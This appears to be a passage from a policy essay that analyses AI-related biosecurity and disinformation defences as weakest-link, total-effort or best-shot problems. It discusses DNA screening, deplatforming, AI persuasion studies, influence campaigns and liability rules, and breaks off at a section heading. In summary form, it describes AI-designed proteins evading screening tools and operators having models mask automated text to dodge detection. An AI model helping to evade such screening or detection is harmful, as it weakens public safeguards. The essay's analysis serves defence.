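A screening tool that looks for known sequences may miss a new one with the same function. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a study led by Microsoft and published in *Science* in October 2025, tested this risk. The researchers used openly available AI design software to create altered versions of proteins of concern, and found that some of the screening tools DNA suppliers use couldn't reliably recognize them.

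The team worked with others to write patches before publishing. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, the work took ten months, and the patches went to DNA suppliers around the world. With the patches, the tools detected an average of 97 percent of the altered versions most likely to keep their original function. The researchers estimated that likelihood by computer, so the study doesn't show how many of the altered proteins would have worked.

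As with software flaws, finding the weakness and writing the patches was close to a best-shot problem, but installing the patches is a weakest-link problem. One tool could still do much worse than the 97 percent average across tools.

The patches also dealt with the design software of 2025. Monrad and colleagues warn that AI agents have since become so capable that many screening methods may be inadequate without further repairs. In response, Sentinel is supporting new screening algorithms. Suppliers therefore need to keep updating their tools, and a two-year-old test certificate may be weak evidence of how a tool would perform now.

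### Where the law requires screening

Nucleic acid screening in the United States began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and private companies began trying to prevent misuse. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that carries penalties, but it binds only recipients of federal funding for life sciences research.

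The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, describes the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Federal grant recipients will have to buy any synthetic DNA, and any benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test suppliers and their software instead of accepting their own assurances. An institution that breaks the rules could lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

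This should raise the average standard, but it may not raise the lowest one. Suppose the 19 careful suppliers in the example all sell to university laboratories and the twentieth sells only to private customers. The 19 will seek certification, but the twentieth can continue without screening and save the cost. NTI makes the same point about such suppliers. The policy could also make it harder to keep secret which suppliers lack certificates, because grant recipients need to know which ones have them.

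*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on *Science*'s coverage, quotes experts who welcome the policy but point out other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about orders too short to require screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules apply to new benchtop machines, while many older ones are already in use. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the older machines. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly.

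Benchtop machines matter because their owners don't need to order from a supplier. The new policy requires each machine to refuse any job that approved screening software hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Sentinel considers securing these machines necessary to its goals, but Monrad and colleagues don't know of anyone who works on it full-time.

Congress could close the gap for private buyers. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to write rules for the gene synthesis industry. According to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, the bill would require screening by every supplier that sells to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests. NTI wants Congress to combine it with a similar House bill and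 pass the result early in the next Congress.

Major American suppliers support legislation that covers the whole market, and they have a commercial reason to. If screening adds $5 to the cost of an order, a company that skips it can charge $5 less. A rule for everyone removes that advantage, which would remain in part of the market if the rule covered only grant recipients.

Foreign suppliers are another potential weak link. In its proposal for a Biotech Act, the European Commission identifies "divergent or absent national rules" on screening as a problem. The Act, proposed in December 2025, would introduce screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. It was still a proposal in April 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so it didn't yet oblige anyone to screen.

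The United Kingdom's 2024 screening guidance was voluntary. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that standards could spread without a treaty. If suppliers must screen to sell in the United States, foreign companies may start screening to keep their American customers. This should work well for large exporters, but a small supplier with no American customers loses nothing by ignoring the rule, and in a weakest-link problem one such supplier could be all an attacker needs.

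Even universal screening would cover only one way to obtain dangerous material. Gronvall points out that people can alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. Sentinel is starting a program on other parts of the supply chain, including contract research companies, automated laboratories, and stocks of live pathogens. Contract and automated laboratories deserve attention because attackers' lack of practical skill protects the public only if they can't hire someone else to do the work. AI developers' safeguards add another barrier, but an attacker can choose whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards.

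### After a release

Once a pathogen is spreading, adding barriers at the earlier steps can't stop that outbreak. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats prevention as one part of biological defense, alongside detection, attribution, response and resilience. The defenses that come after prevention don't all have the same structure.

Developing a vaccine is close to a best-shot problem, since one good design can protect people everywhere. But nobody knows in advance which design will work, so giving all the money to the leading team would be risky. If five teams try different designs and each has an independent 30 percent chance of success within a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 percent. If all five use the same design, and so all succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 30 percent.

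Vaccine production is a total-effort problem rather than a weakest-link one, because doses from one factory add to doses from another. Vaccination is also a total-effort problem, up to a point, and people may free-ride on their neighbors' immunity.

Containing an outbreak is closer to a weakest-link problem, because a country that fails to control the disease keeps sending cases to others. But the other countries can limit how far imported cases spread. Suppose each case in a well-run country infects 0.8 other people on average. An imported case then leads to about 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 cases in all, including itself. If the country improves its contact tracing so that each case infects only 0.5 others, the total falls to 2. With 100 imported cases a week, this reduces the resulting cases from about 500 to 200.

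Containing a disease is a weaker-link good, because a country benefits from its own efforts but can't bring its cases to zero while new ones keep arriving from abroad. Ending the disease everywhere is a pure weakest-link problem, because the disease survives as long as one place fails to stop it.

Containment also gives vaccine developers time. If cases double every week, they grow about 1,000-fold during a ten-week wait for a vaccine. If control measures lengthen the doubling time to two weeks, they grow 32-fold over the same period. A country that contributes nothing to vaccine research can still make it much more valuable by slowing the outbreak.

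Cleaner air and protective equipment are closer to total effort. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect two others, and filtering the air in a building cuts transmission there by 60 percent. The standard epidemic model then gives these results:

| Share of contacts in filtered buildings | People each case infects at first | Share of the population eventually infected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 80% |
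| 25% | 1.7 | 69% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 51% |
| 75% | 1.1 | 18% |
| All | 0.8 | Outbreak dies out |

Filters are equally useful in any buildings where the same number of contacts take place, and one building without a filter doesn't cancel the benefit of the others. Each additional quarter of contacts covered lowers the number of people each case infects by 0.3, but the first quarter spares 11 percent of the population and the third spares 33 percent. A program that stops early therefore misses the largest benefit.

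Building owners will probably install too few filters if left alone, because much of the benefit goes to people their visitors would otherwise have infected. Free riding should be less of a problem with good masks, which protect the wearer. Protective equipment can also be partly a weakest-link problem. If a city can't function without its power plant, waterworks and food deliveries, equipping two of those workforces won't make up for the absence of the third.

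### When one success is enough

One could object that these percentages are irrelevant. A pathogen that spreads by itself can harm everyone after a single success, even if the average supplier is careful and the average novice fails.

The objection is right about averages across suppliers, at least when the attacker knows whom to ask. It is also right about averages across attackers, which can hide the people who pose most of the risk. Suppose 1,000 novices each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and ten skilled people each have a 1 percent chance. The chance that at least one person succeeds is about 10 percent, nearly all of it from the skilled group. AI that made the novices five times as likely to succeed would raise the total to 14 percent, while AI that only doubled the skilled group's chances would raise it to 19 percent. A trial with novices could therefore show a large effect,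 or none, without measuring most of the risk.

Despite this objection, an imperfect barrier that lowers each attempt's chance of success is still worth having. At the original 0.6 percent chance from the five-step example, the risk that at least one attempt succeeds is 6 percent for ten independent attempts and 47 percent for 100. Halving the chance per attempt cuts these figures to 3 percent and 27 percent, so the proportional benefit shrinks as attempts become more common. This is another reason to value reports to the police, which can reduce the number of attempts as well as their chance of success.

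A release also doesn't determine the outcome by itself, though the objection assumes it does. In the air-filter example, the same pathogen infects 80 percent of the population or dies out, depending on what people have done to prepare. Gronvall calls DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Those investments don't depend on finding the laxest supplier, and they would also help against a natural pandemic, which screening cannot prevent.

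## Is defense against AI disinformation a total-effort problem?

A false story does more harm if more people see it, or if it changes more of what they believe or do. When a social media platform keeps the story from half of its users, those people escape the harm even if every other platform does nothing. This is the case for treating disinformation as a total-effort problem. Harm is roughly a sum over platforms,

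harm = (views on platform 1 × effect per view) + (views on platform 2 × effect per view) + …

and each platform's work subtracts something from it.

Suppose three platforms account for 50, 30 and 20 percent of all views of false content. If the two largest block 80 percent of those views on their platforms and the third blocks nothing, total views fall by 0.8 × (50 + 30) = 64 percent. If the three were instead entrances to one company's network, an intruder could use the third, and securing the other two would achieve little.

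The sum looks worse if some of the blocked content moves. If a quarter of the blocked views reappear on the third platform, its share grows from 20 to 36, and the total falls by only 48 percent. The third platform's own efforts then matter more:

| Share of blocked views that moves to the third platform | Cut in total views if only the two largest act | Further cut if the third also blocks 80% |
|---|---|---|
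| None | 64% | 16 points |
| A quarter | 48% | 29 points |
| Half | 32% | 42 points |
| All | 0% | 67 points |

The last column assumes that content the third platform blocks cannot move elsewhere. Defense is a total-effort problem if blocked content never moves to another platform. If all of it moves, the two largest platforms achieve nothing until the third one acts, much as in a weakest-link problem.

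### What happened after large removals

The best evidence on displacement comes from January 2021, before AI-written posts were common. After the attack on the US Capitol, Twitter removed 70,000 accounts that spread misinformation. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe et al., 2024) followed more than 500,000 active users and found that less misinformation circulated after the removals. According to *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024), followers of the removed accounts had less to reshare, and some other habitual spreaders left voluntarily. McCabe and colleagues couldn't reliably measure the size of the effect, because so much else happened that week. They also studied only Twitter, so misinformation could have increased elsewhere.

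Activity probably did move to other fringe sites after the closure of Parler, a lightly moderated network popular with conspiracy theorists and the far right. Amazon stopped hosting Parler on January 11, 2021, and the site stayed offline until February 25. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used tracking data from 344 Parler users and 652 similar people who used other fringe sites. Among Parler's mobile users, the chance of visiting Parler on a given day fell by 17.6 percentage points, while the chance of visiting another fringe site rose by 15.9. On desktop computers, the first fell by 7.4 points and the second rose by 10.9. Parler users' total activity on fringe sites didn't fall significantly, which puts this case near the bottom row of the table.

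Rival sites such as Gab and Rumble prospered during the shutdown. A careless defender against hacking usually suffers along with everyone else, but a careless platform can gain users because of its competitors' efforts. That gives it a commercial reason to stay careless, which is stronger than the ordinary incentive to free ride.

Bans on individual people seem to displace less activity to other sites. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) measured the attention banned influencers received on Google and Wikipedia, regardless of where they had moved. After 12 months, attention had fallen by 63 percent on Google and 43 percent on Wikipedia, and people banned for misinformation seemed to lose more than the rest. A banned influencer has to persuade an audience to follow them to a new site, while Parler's users could find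 similar content on a site like it.

The audience they find may also be harder to influence, because it already agrees with them. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* found that people banned from Twitter were more active on the alternative network Gettr than similar people who still had Twitter accounts, but their audience there was politically uniform. In the three-platform example, if a quarter of the blocked views move elsewhere and each of those has a quarter of its original effect, views fall by 48 percent and harm falls by 60 percent.

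Users can also become less active when their community moves. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* studied users who moved to the site Voat after Reddit banned two communities, and found that they generally posted less than they had on Reddit. Talk of moving doesn't reliably show how many people move. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) found that such talk can diverge from actual activity on Voat.

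Some users who dislike a removal stay on the platform. Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, tracked 1,778 accounts and found that users did not generally leave Twitter, although conservative users were less likely to remain active. Those who stayed became more polarized at first, then moved back toward the center. The benefits of removal can also fade. *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that vaccine misinformation fell sharply in the political community targeted by the January removals, but the drop later partly reversed.

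Total effort is therefore a fair description of banning individual accounts on a large platform, although bans achieve less when users move elsewhere. Closing one fringe site while similar ones stay open is much closer to a weakest-link problem. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest acting against several such sites at once.

### How much a conversation with AI changes minds

AI could also increase the effect of each exposure. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments in which British adults discussed politics with one of 19 AI models. The experiments covered 707 issues and included more than 91,000 conversations in which the AI tried to persuade the participant. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The average conversation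 moved them 9.4 points toward the AI's position, and the researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them 15.9 points.

These effects are large for conversations that averaged nine minutes. Participants who talked to GPT-4o retained between 36 and 42 percent of the original shift one month later. The conversations were also 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Tailoring the argument to the person, which many people fear most, never added more than one point.

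But the participants were paid to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people will choose to have long political arguments with an AI. Suppose a campaign persuades 1,000 people to chat and moves each of them by 9.4 points, for a total of 9,400 points. A post that moves each reader by only a tenth of a point has a larger total effect, 40,000 points, if 400,000 people see it. A platform that limits the reach of ordinary posts may therefore prevent more harm than one that concentrates on the most persuasive chatbots.

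The newest models are more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people over 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions, did, and 4.1 points more after the debaters had practiced against it. The lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI write messages as short as the debaters' and take as long to reply.

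A messaging platform could in principle use this finding by limiting how fast and how much an account can write. But that would still leave AI about as persuasive as a champion debater, and a campaign could run thousands of these conversations at once. The limits also wouldn't apply to a campaign that hosts its own chatbot.

AI developers' safeguards offer weak protection against disinformation because even small open-weight models can be persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, extra training raised the effect of one such model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic has seen people move to open-source models when its safeguards or bans made Claude too inconvenient. As with phishing, safeguards protect the public only as well as those on the laxest capable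 model, but platforms can still limit how many people see the disinformation.

### How far AI-run campaigns have reached

AI companies have begun to publish what they find when they ban the operators of influence campaigns, which try to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. They rate each campaign on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, where the content stayed within one community on one platform, to Category Six, the most serious. The ratings in the table come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes nine operations, and from two OpenAI reports, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

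| Campaign | Output or means of distribution | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese campaign about US technology and tariffs (OpenAI) | Comments and cartoons on X | One |
| French advertising agency, for paying clients (Anthropic) | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Turkish company's election platform for Malaysia (Anthropic) | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | Two |
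| One person in rural Bangladesh (Anthropic) | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | Three |
| Russian promotion of a supposed think tank (OpenAI) | Social media posts, plus Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low Three |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | Daily broadcasts on an FM radio station | Four |

The French agency published thousands of articles in about 20 languages, and hardly anyone seems to have read them. The Russian operation did better because it had a radio station. Anthropic found that the widest genuine reach came through state media. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that the popularity of the posting accounts mattered more than the use of AI. AI has made false content cheap to produce, but these campaigns mostly lacked an audience.

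The ratings can't show that AI-run campaigns are harmless. The companies see only the campaigns they catch, and Anthropic stopped several before they could build an audience. The scale also measures how far content spread, not whether anyone believed it.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) note in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content from Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, and that the campaign had no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. If a million users saw such content ten million times in total, with the same split, the 1 percent would see it an average of 700 times each and everyone else about three times. The 700th view probably changes very little, so a count of total views can overstate the harm. For the same reason, removing half of all views helps less if most of the removed views went to the same few people.

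Cheap content can also make a platform's defenses less effective. Former Facebook employee Frances Haugen, quoted in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026), points out that operators can keep changing a post slightly until some versions get through. If a filter catches each version 80 percent of the time, independently, an operator who posts five versions has a 67 percent chance that at least one survives. An operator who posts five times as much can expect as many surviving posts as before the filter existed. Because followers are harder to replace than posts, platforms have a reason to remove established accounts as well as their posts.

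### Slower damage to trust

Schroeder and colleagues expect "swarms" of AI personas that remember past conversations, adapt to each community and coordinate without posting the same text. Studies of single campaigns could miss this threat. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, a summary of their article, calls fake consensus the main danger. People judge what is normal partly by what others around them seem to think.

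A few fake members can distort a small community in this way. Suppose 8 of 20 people in a local forum support a proposal. Ten fake members who support it would raise apparent support from 40 to 60 percent. The same shift in a forum of 2,000 people would take 1,000 fake members. The small forum may account for a tiny share of all views, so a platform that allocates its moderators by views will leave it almost unprotected.

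A loss of trust can also spread beyond the platform that caused it. If people discover thousands of fake users on one network, they may start to doubt real people on every network. One careless platform then does damage out of proportion to its share of views, which makes this a weaker-link problem. Schroeder and colleagues add that some operators of fake accounts may even welcome exposure, because news of the manipulation itself creates confusion.

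Removing more accounts isn't always better, because platforms will mistake some real people for bots. Suppose a network has a million real users and 5,000 fake ones, and its detector catches 80 percent of the fakes but wrongly flags 1 percent of the real users. The detector flags 4,000 fake accounts and 10,000 real people. Banning them all may damage trust in the network more than leaving the fakes up would.

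The article warns about what could happen and acknowledges that field experiments have found at most modest shifts in attitudes. The French agency's network was still crude in September 2025, when its supposedly independent sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another. Better coordination would have been harder to spot. It is reasonable to expect small effects from most campaigns today and still prepare for a gradual loss of trust, which an experiment lasting a few weeks would be unlikely to detect.

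### When one gap is enough

Total views are a poor measure of harm when a single deception can do most of the damage. For example, a scammer might fake a video call in which a company's chief executive tells an employee to make an urgent payment. The call goes straight to the employee, so no platform has a chance to limit its reach.

Suppose 200 employees can each order a large payment, and a fraudster who tries all of them has an independent 2 percent chance of fooling each one. The chance that at least one pays is 98 percent. This is a weakest-link problem, because the fraudster needs only one employee to make a mistake. Training that halved each employee's chance of a mistake would still leave a risk of 87 percent. Allowing only three employees to order payments would reduce the risk to 6 percent. Keeping all 200 but requiring a second person to confirm each payment would reduce it to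 8 percent, if that person also had an independent 2 percent chance of being fooled. Combining the three-employee limit with the second confirmation would reduce it to about 0.1 percent.

On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes it as probably AI-generated and linked to Russia, and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims. Someone who had never seen the video could therefore encounter the accusation by asking a chatbot about the candidate, even if the video had been removed from social media.

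A correction needs time to spread, so a fake clip that appears the evening before election day leaves no time for a warning. By contrast, Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) describes another campaign attributed to Russia, which ran long enough for members of Congress to warn the public before the election.

Even then, one gap changes the result only if it shifts enough votes to erase the margin of victory. Suppose a candidate leads by 1,000 votes, and a forged clip would cut that lead by 4,000 if nobody blocked it. If the two largest platforms in the earlier example block it completely and none of it moves to the third, the candidate loses 800 votes and still wins. If the clip is persuasive enough to shift 10,000 votes, the candidate loses 2,000 through the third platform, which is enough to change the result. Blocking reduces the votes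 lost in both cases, but in the second it doesn't reduce them enough.

A false alarm about a bank can start a run because people who withdraw their money frighten others into doing the same. Suppose a fake news report leads customers to withdraw 2 percent of deposits, and each dollar withdrawn leads others to withdraw another 50 cents on average. Withdrawals then total 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 percent of deposits. If each dollar leads to another 80 cents, they total 10 percent. A bank that can pay out 8 percent without selling assets at a loss survives the first case but not the second.

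In the second case, halving the number of people who see the report would save the bank, because the total would fall to 5 percent. Defense is still a total effort by the platforms, but it helps only once they have done enough. But if each withdrawal leads to more than one other, even a few people seeing the report on one platform can start a run that grows until the bank is out of money. The better defense is to reduce how many further withdrawals each one causes. Deposit insurance does this by giving most customers less reason to panic, and it works whether or not any platform removes the report.

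### Labels, signatures and fact-checks

Platforms could label AI-generated content instead of removing it. An AI tool can add a visible label or a hidden watermark to its output. For this to help a viewer, the tool has to add the mark, the mark has to survive editing and uploading, and the platform has to show it. If tools mark 80 percent of AI-generated content, 75 percent of those marks survive, and platforms show 60 percent of the marks that survive, viewers see a label on 36 percent of the content. If platforms showed 90 percent of the surviving marks, viewers would see a label on 54 percent. Each additional tool or platform that takes part contributes something, so labeling is mostly a total-effort problem when the people making the content aren't trying to deceive anyone.

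Labeling AI content is a weakest-link problem when people intend to deceive, because they can choose a tool that adds no label or remove the label afterward. Operators in Anthropic's cases asked the model to make its text sound less automated and removed identifying data from their files. Widespread labels could also help a forger, since viewers may assume that anything without a label is real.

Disclosure of AI use is incomplete even in open political advertising. Researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million by October 2026, and Xinhua reports that much of this content didn't disclose it. The figure had reached $187 million by November 12 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). These ads aren't necessarily false. Because the advertisers were paying for reach, platforms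 had a chance to require disclosure before selling it. A platform can refuse an ad that lacks a declaration about AI use more easily than it can find every unlabeled post.

The alternative is to mark what is genuine. A camera or a news organization can attach a digital signature that records where a file came from, known as its provenance. A forger can't easily copy the signature, so the absence of one becomes a warning, but only once nearly all genuine material has one. Suppose there are 1,000 genuine news clips and 10 forgeries, and none of the forgeries has a valid signature:

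| Genuine clips with a signature | Genuine clips without one | Chance that an unsigned clip is forged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 1% |
| 50% | 500 | 2% |
| 90% | 100 | 9% |
| 99% | 10 | 50% |

Raising adoption of a signing standard from 10 to 50 percent barely changes how strongly a missing signature suggests that a clip is forged, while the last few percent make it a serious warning. Early adopters can prove that their own clips are genuine, but they do little to expose forgeries. As with protection on a computer network, adopting the standard becomes more valuable as others do so, so a few large camera makers and news agencies might lead the rest to adopt it. If small newsrooms never did, a missing signature would remain a weak warning, and viewers would wrongly distrust those newsrooms' genuine clips.

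Fact-checks and detection methods are closer to a best-shot problem, because one good investigation can serve everyone. A tip from the investigators at All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to the operation in the Central African Republic, and Anthropic shares the web addresses and accounts it finds with other companies. One list of 70 fake news sites is enough for every platform to block them, although each platform still has to use it.

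AI can also make fact-checking cheaper. In the 2025 persuasion study, an AI model with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). But the study also showed a limit of fact-checking. Even in the most persuasive conditions, about 70 percent of the AI's claims were accurate, and telling one model to invent facts didn't make it significantly more persuasive. A campaign can mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention, and a fact-checker who examines each claim separately would find little to correct.

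## Which investments, rules and subsidies suit each structure?

Left to themselves, the hospital and the clinic invest too little under all three structures, but for different reasons. A policy that corrects the shortfall under one structure may do nothing under the others, or make things worse.

### Total effort: charge or pay the cheapest defender

Take the earlier case in which the clinic can produce a unit of effort for 0.5, but the hospital still does all the work at a cost of 1 per unit. Varian proposes fining the defender who can lower the chance of failure most cheaply, by an amount equal to everyone else's loss. Here the clinic would pay 10 if the system failed. It then chooses its effort x to maximize

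4P(x) − 10(1 − P(x)) − 0.5x

(Varian's conference text has a plus sign before the fine, but the result that follows requires a minus.) Success is now worth 14 to the clinic, the same as its value to the pair, so the clinic supplies the optimal 3.33 units. The pair nets 11.83, not counting the fine, which only transfers money. If the hospital were fined 4 instead, it would supply 2.64 units at twice the clinic's unit cost, for a net benefit of 10.36.

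To set such a fine, a regulator has to know who the cheapest defender is, but a subsidy can sometimes get that defender to act without the regulator knowing. Paying everyone the same percentage of their costs doesn't work, because the hospital still has the higher ratio of value to cost. A flat payment per unit does work, because it covers a larger share of a low cost. At 0.36 per unit, the clinic's own cost falls to 0.14 and it supplies about the optimal amount, while the hospital supplies nothing. Rewards for finding software flaws work this way if they pay the same for a flaw whoever finds it.

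Subsidies can also displace private spending. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells one AI model to several competing companies, each of which can add safety training of its own. The developer may invest too little, because its fees recover only part of what its safety work is worth to the companies. But each company tops up the developer's work only to the level it wants. If that level is 5 units and the developer's contribution rises from 2 to 4, the company cuts its own from 3 to 1. Subsidizing the developer saves the companies money, but the product gets no safer until they have stopped adding anything. (Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks.)

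### Weakest link: set a level and hold everyone to it

In the earlier network with two entrances, where each unit of effort costs either defender 1, the optimum is 1.95 units each. The best the defenders reach when acting separately is 1.39 units each.

Strict liability, under which a defender pays for the other's loss however careful it was, fails here. If the hospital must compensate the clinic, the clinic gets its 4 whether or not the records are safe, so it makes no effort and the network is certain to fail. This wouldn't matter under total effort in Varian's model, because the compensated defender shouldn't do any work anyway. Making each defender pay the other's loss doesn't help either. The hospital then acts as if it had 4 at stake and the clinic as if it had 10, so the best equilibrium is still 1.39.

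Varian shows that a negligence rule can lead defenders to take the optimal level of care. A court sets that level as the standard, and a defender pays for the other's loss only if it fell short. When the hospital meets the standard of 1.95, the clinic's expected net benefit is 1.48 if it also meets the standard, but about 0.05 if it falls just short, because it then owes the hospital 10 whenever the network fails.

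Varian notes that other equilibria can survive, and the legal standard then helps by giving everyone a level to expect from the others. In this example, the standard leaves only the equilibrium in which both defenders meet it, provided that a careless defender is liable even when the other was careless too. The hospital gains by meeting the standard whatever the clinic does, because that frees it from liability, and once the hospital meets it, the clinic does too.

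The standard should also be precise. In the Vienna experiment, even slight uncertainty about the required contribution halved the success rate of weakest-link groups that had made pledges. A law that requires "reasonable" security without defining it may create the same problem.

A negligence rule can also produce the optimum under total effort, but it needs a different standard. With equal costs, requiring 1.32 units from each party would give the optimal total of 2.64. If the clinic's costs were lower, the standard should put all the work on the clinic. A regulator who is unsure of the structure can therefore choose a negligence rule with some confidence, but not the level of effort it should require.

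### The case for paying the laggard

A standard can demand more from a laggard than the laggard gains. Suppose twenty defenders share a network whose reliability is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the lowest effort any of them makes. Each unit of effort costs a defender 1, and success is worth 10 to nineteen of them and 2 to the laggard. Acting in its own interest, the laggard stops at ln 2 ≈ 0.69 units, which holds reliability at 0.50 for everyone. Raising all twenty efforts together costs 20 per unit and has a marginal benefit of 192e^(−x), so the joint optimum is ln 9.6 ≈ 2.26 units each. A standard set at that level would cost the laggard 2.26, which is more than success is worth to it.

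| | Reliability | Laggard's net benefit | Net benefit to each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 0.50 | 0.31 | 4.31 |
| Everyone supplies 2.26, no payment | 0.90 | −0.47 | 6.70 |
| Everyone supplies 2.26, others pay the laggard 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 6.66 |

The payment of 0.78 leaves the laggard no worse off. The other nineteen gain about 45 in total before they pay it, which is 58 times the payment. Spending the same amount on any of the nineteen would not change reliability.

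The payment has to depend on what the laggard does, because a laggard that already had the money would do best to return to a security level of 0.69. If the others can check its bills but not its security level, they could pay 79 percent of its costs. The laggard would then do best to choose 2.26, but their payment would rise to 1.79.

The nineteen could also disconnect the laggard, and each would then net 6.70. Paying therefore makes sense only if they can't exclude it or if someone else values its membership. A small clinic may be the only one its patients can reach, and a neglected software component may be inside thousands of products. Disconnecting is better for an old computer that nobody uses.

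Helping one laggard raises protection only to the level of the next-weakest defender. For example, if another defender valued success at 3, reliability would rise no higher than 0.67. When nobody knows who the laggard is, the group could offer each of its twenty members 0.78 for meeting the standard. That would cost about 15.5 in total, much less than the gain of 45, although inspections might be cheaper.

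Payments that go to whoever has the worst security can also reward neglect, since a defender may let its own security decline in order to qualify. Varian similarly notes that overly generous compensation can lead people to seek to be injured. A fund can reduce this problem by choosing recipients by size or income rather than past security, and by paying them only when they reach the required level of security.

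None of this suits a laggard that profits from weak protection, such as a platform that attracts the users its rivals ban. It would demand more than it earns from weak protection in return for improving, and could threaten to weaken its protection again whenever the payments stopped. It is safer to cut it off or make others less dependent on it.

Public money can also fund action against the attacker. In Varian's model of a contest between one defender and one attacker, the side with the lower ratio of cost to gain prevails. Suppose effort costs each side 1, the hospital gains 10 from success and the attacker gains 20. The hospital has to make its maximum effort, and the attacker keeps attacking. If the police more than double the attacker's costs, the attacker gives up. A subsidy that covers more than half of the hospital's costs has the same effect.

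### Best shot: settle who acts

Suppose ten identical hospitals could each build a detection tool for 2.30, and one tool gives all ten a reliability of 0.90. Each values success at 10. If they can't coordinate, the only equilibrium in which they all behave alike is for each to build with a probability of 14 percent. There is then a 22 percent chance that nobody builds and a 42 percent chance that two or more duplicate the work.

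| Arrangement | Net benefit to all ten |
|---|---|
| Each decides separately | 67 |
| The group names one builder, who spends 2.30 | 87.7 |
| The group names one builder and funds it to the optimum of 4.61 | 94.4 |

Choosing the builder is worth about three times as much as the extra funding. A government that only announces a large grant for the best tool may attract several builders without solving the coordination problem.

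When lesser efforts still add something, a small group of contributors may do better than one provider or everybody. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) gives an example of a better-shot good with three countries. The total net benefit is 22 if two countries contribute fully and the third contributes nothing, but 21 if all three contribute fully. A rule agreed in advance can determine who contributes. Arce and Sandler point to peacekeeping, where countries near a crisis tend to send more of the troops. Governments could also use an agreed rule to assign important programs to security teams, with a second team for the most critical ones.

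Weaker-link goods need wider participation, but a mediator can still help. In another of their examples, two countries can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units. Acting separately, one contributes 1 unit and nets 1, while the other contributes nothing and nets 3. Suppose a mediator instead chooses at random among three equally likely combinations, in which both countries contribute 2 or either one contributes 2 and the other 1, and privately tells each country its own amount. Neither country gains by disobeying, and each nets 3.67 on average. But a country told to contribute 2 would do equally well by contributing less, so a real agreement would also need some penalty or goodwill.

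Funders of a best-shot defense should normally share the result with everyone. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that sharing safety advances can also spread dangerous capabilities, and they suggest using trusted intermediaries or disclosing selectively. A tool that finds software flaws can help attackers too, which is a reason to give it to defenders first, as Anthropic did with its restricted release of Mythos Preview.

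### Laws for AI developers

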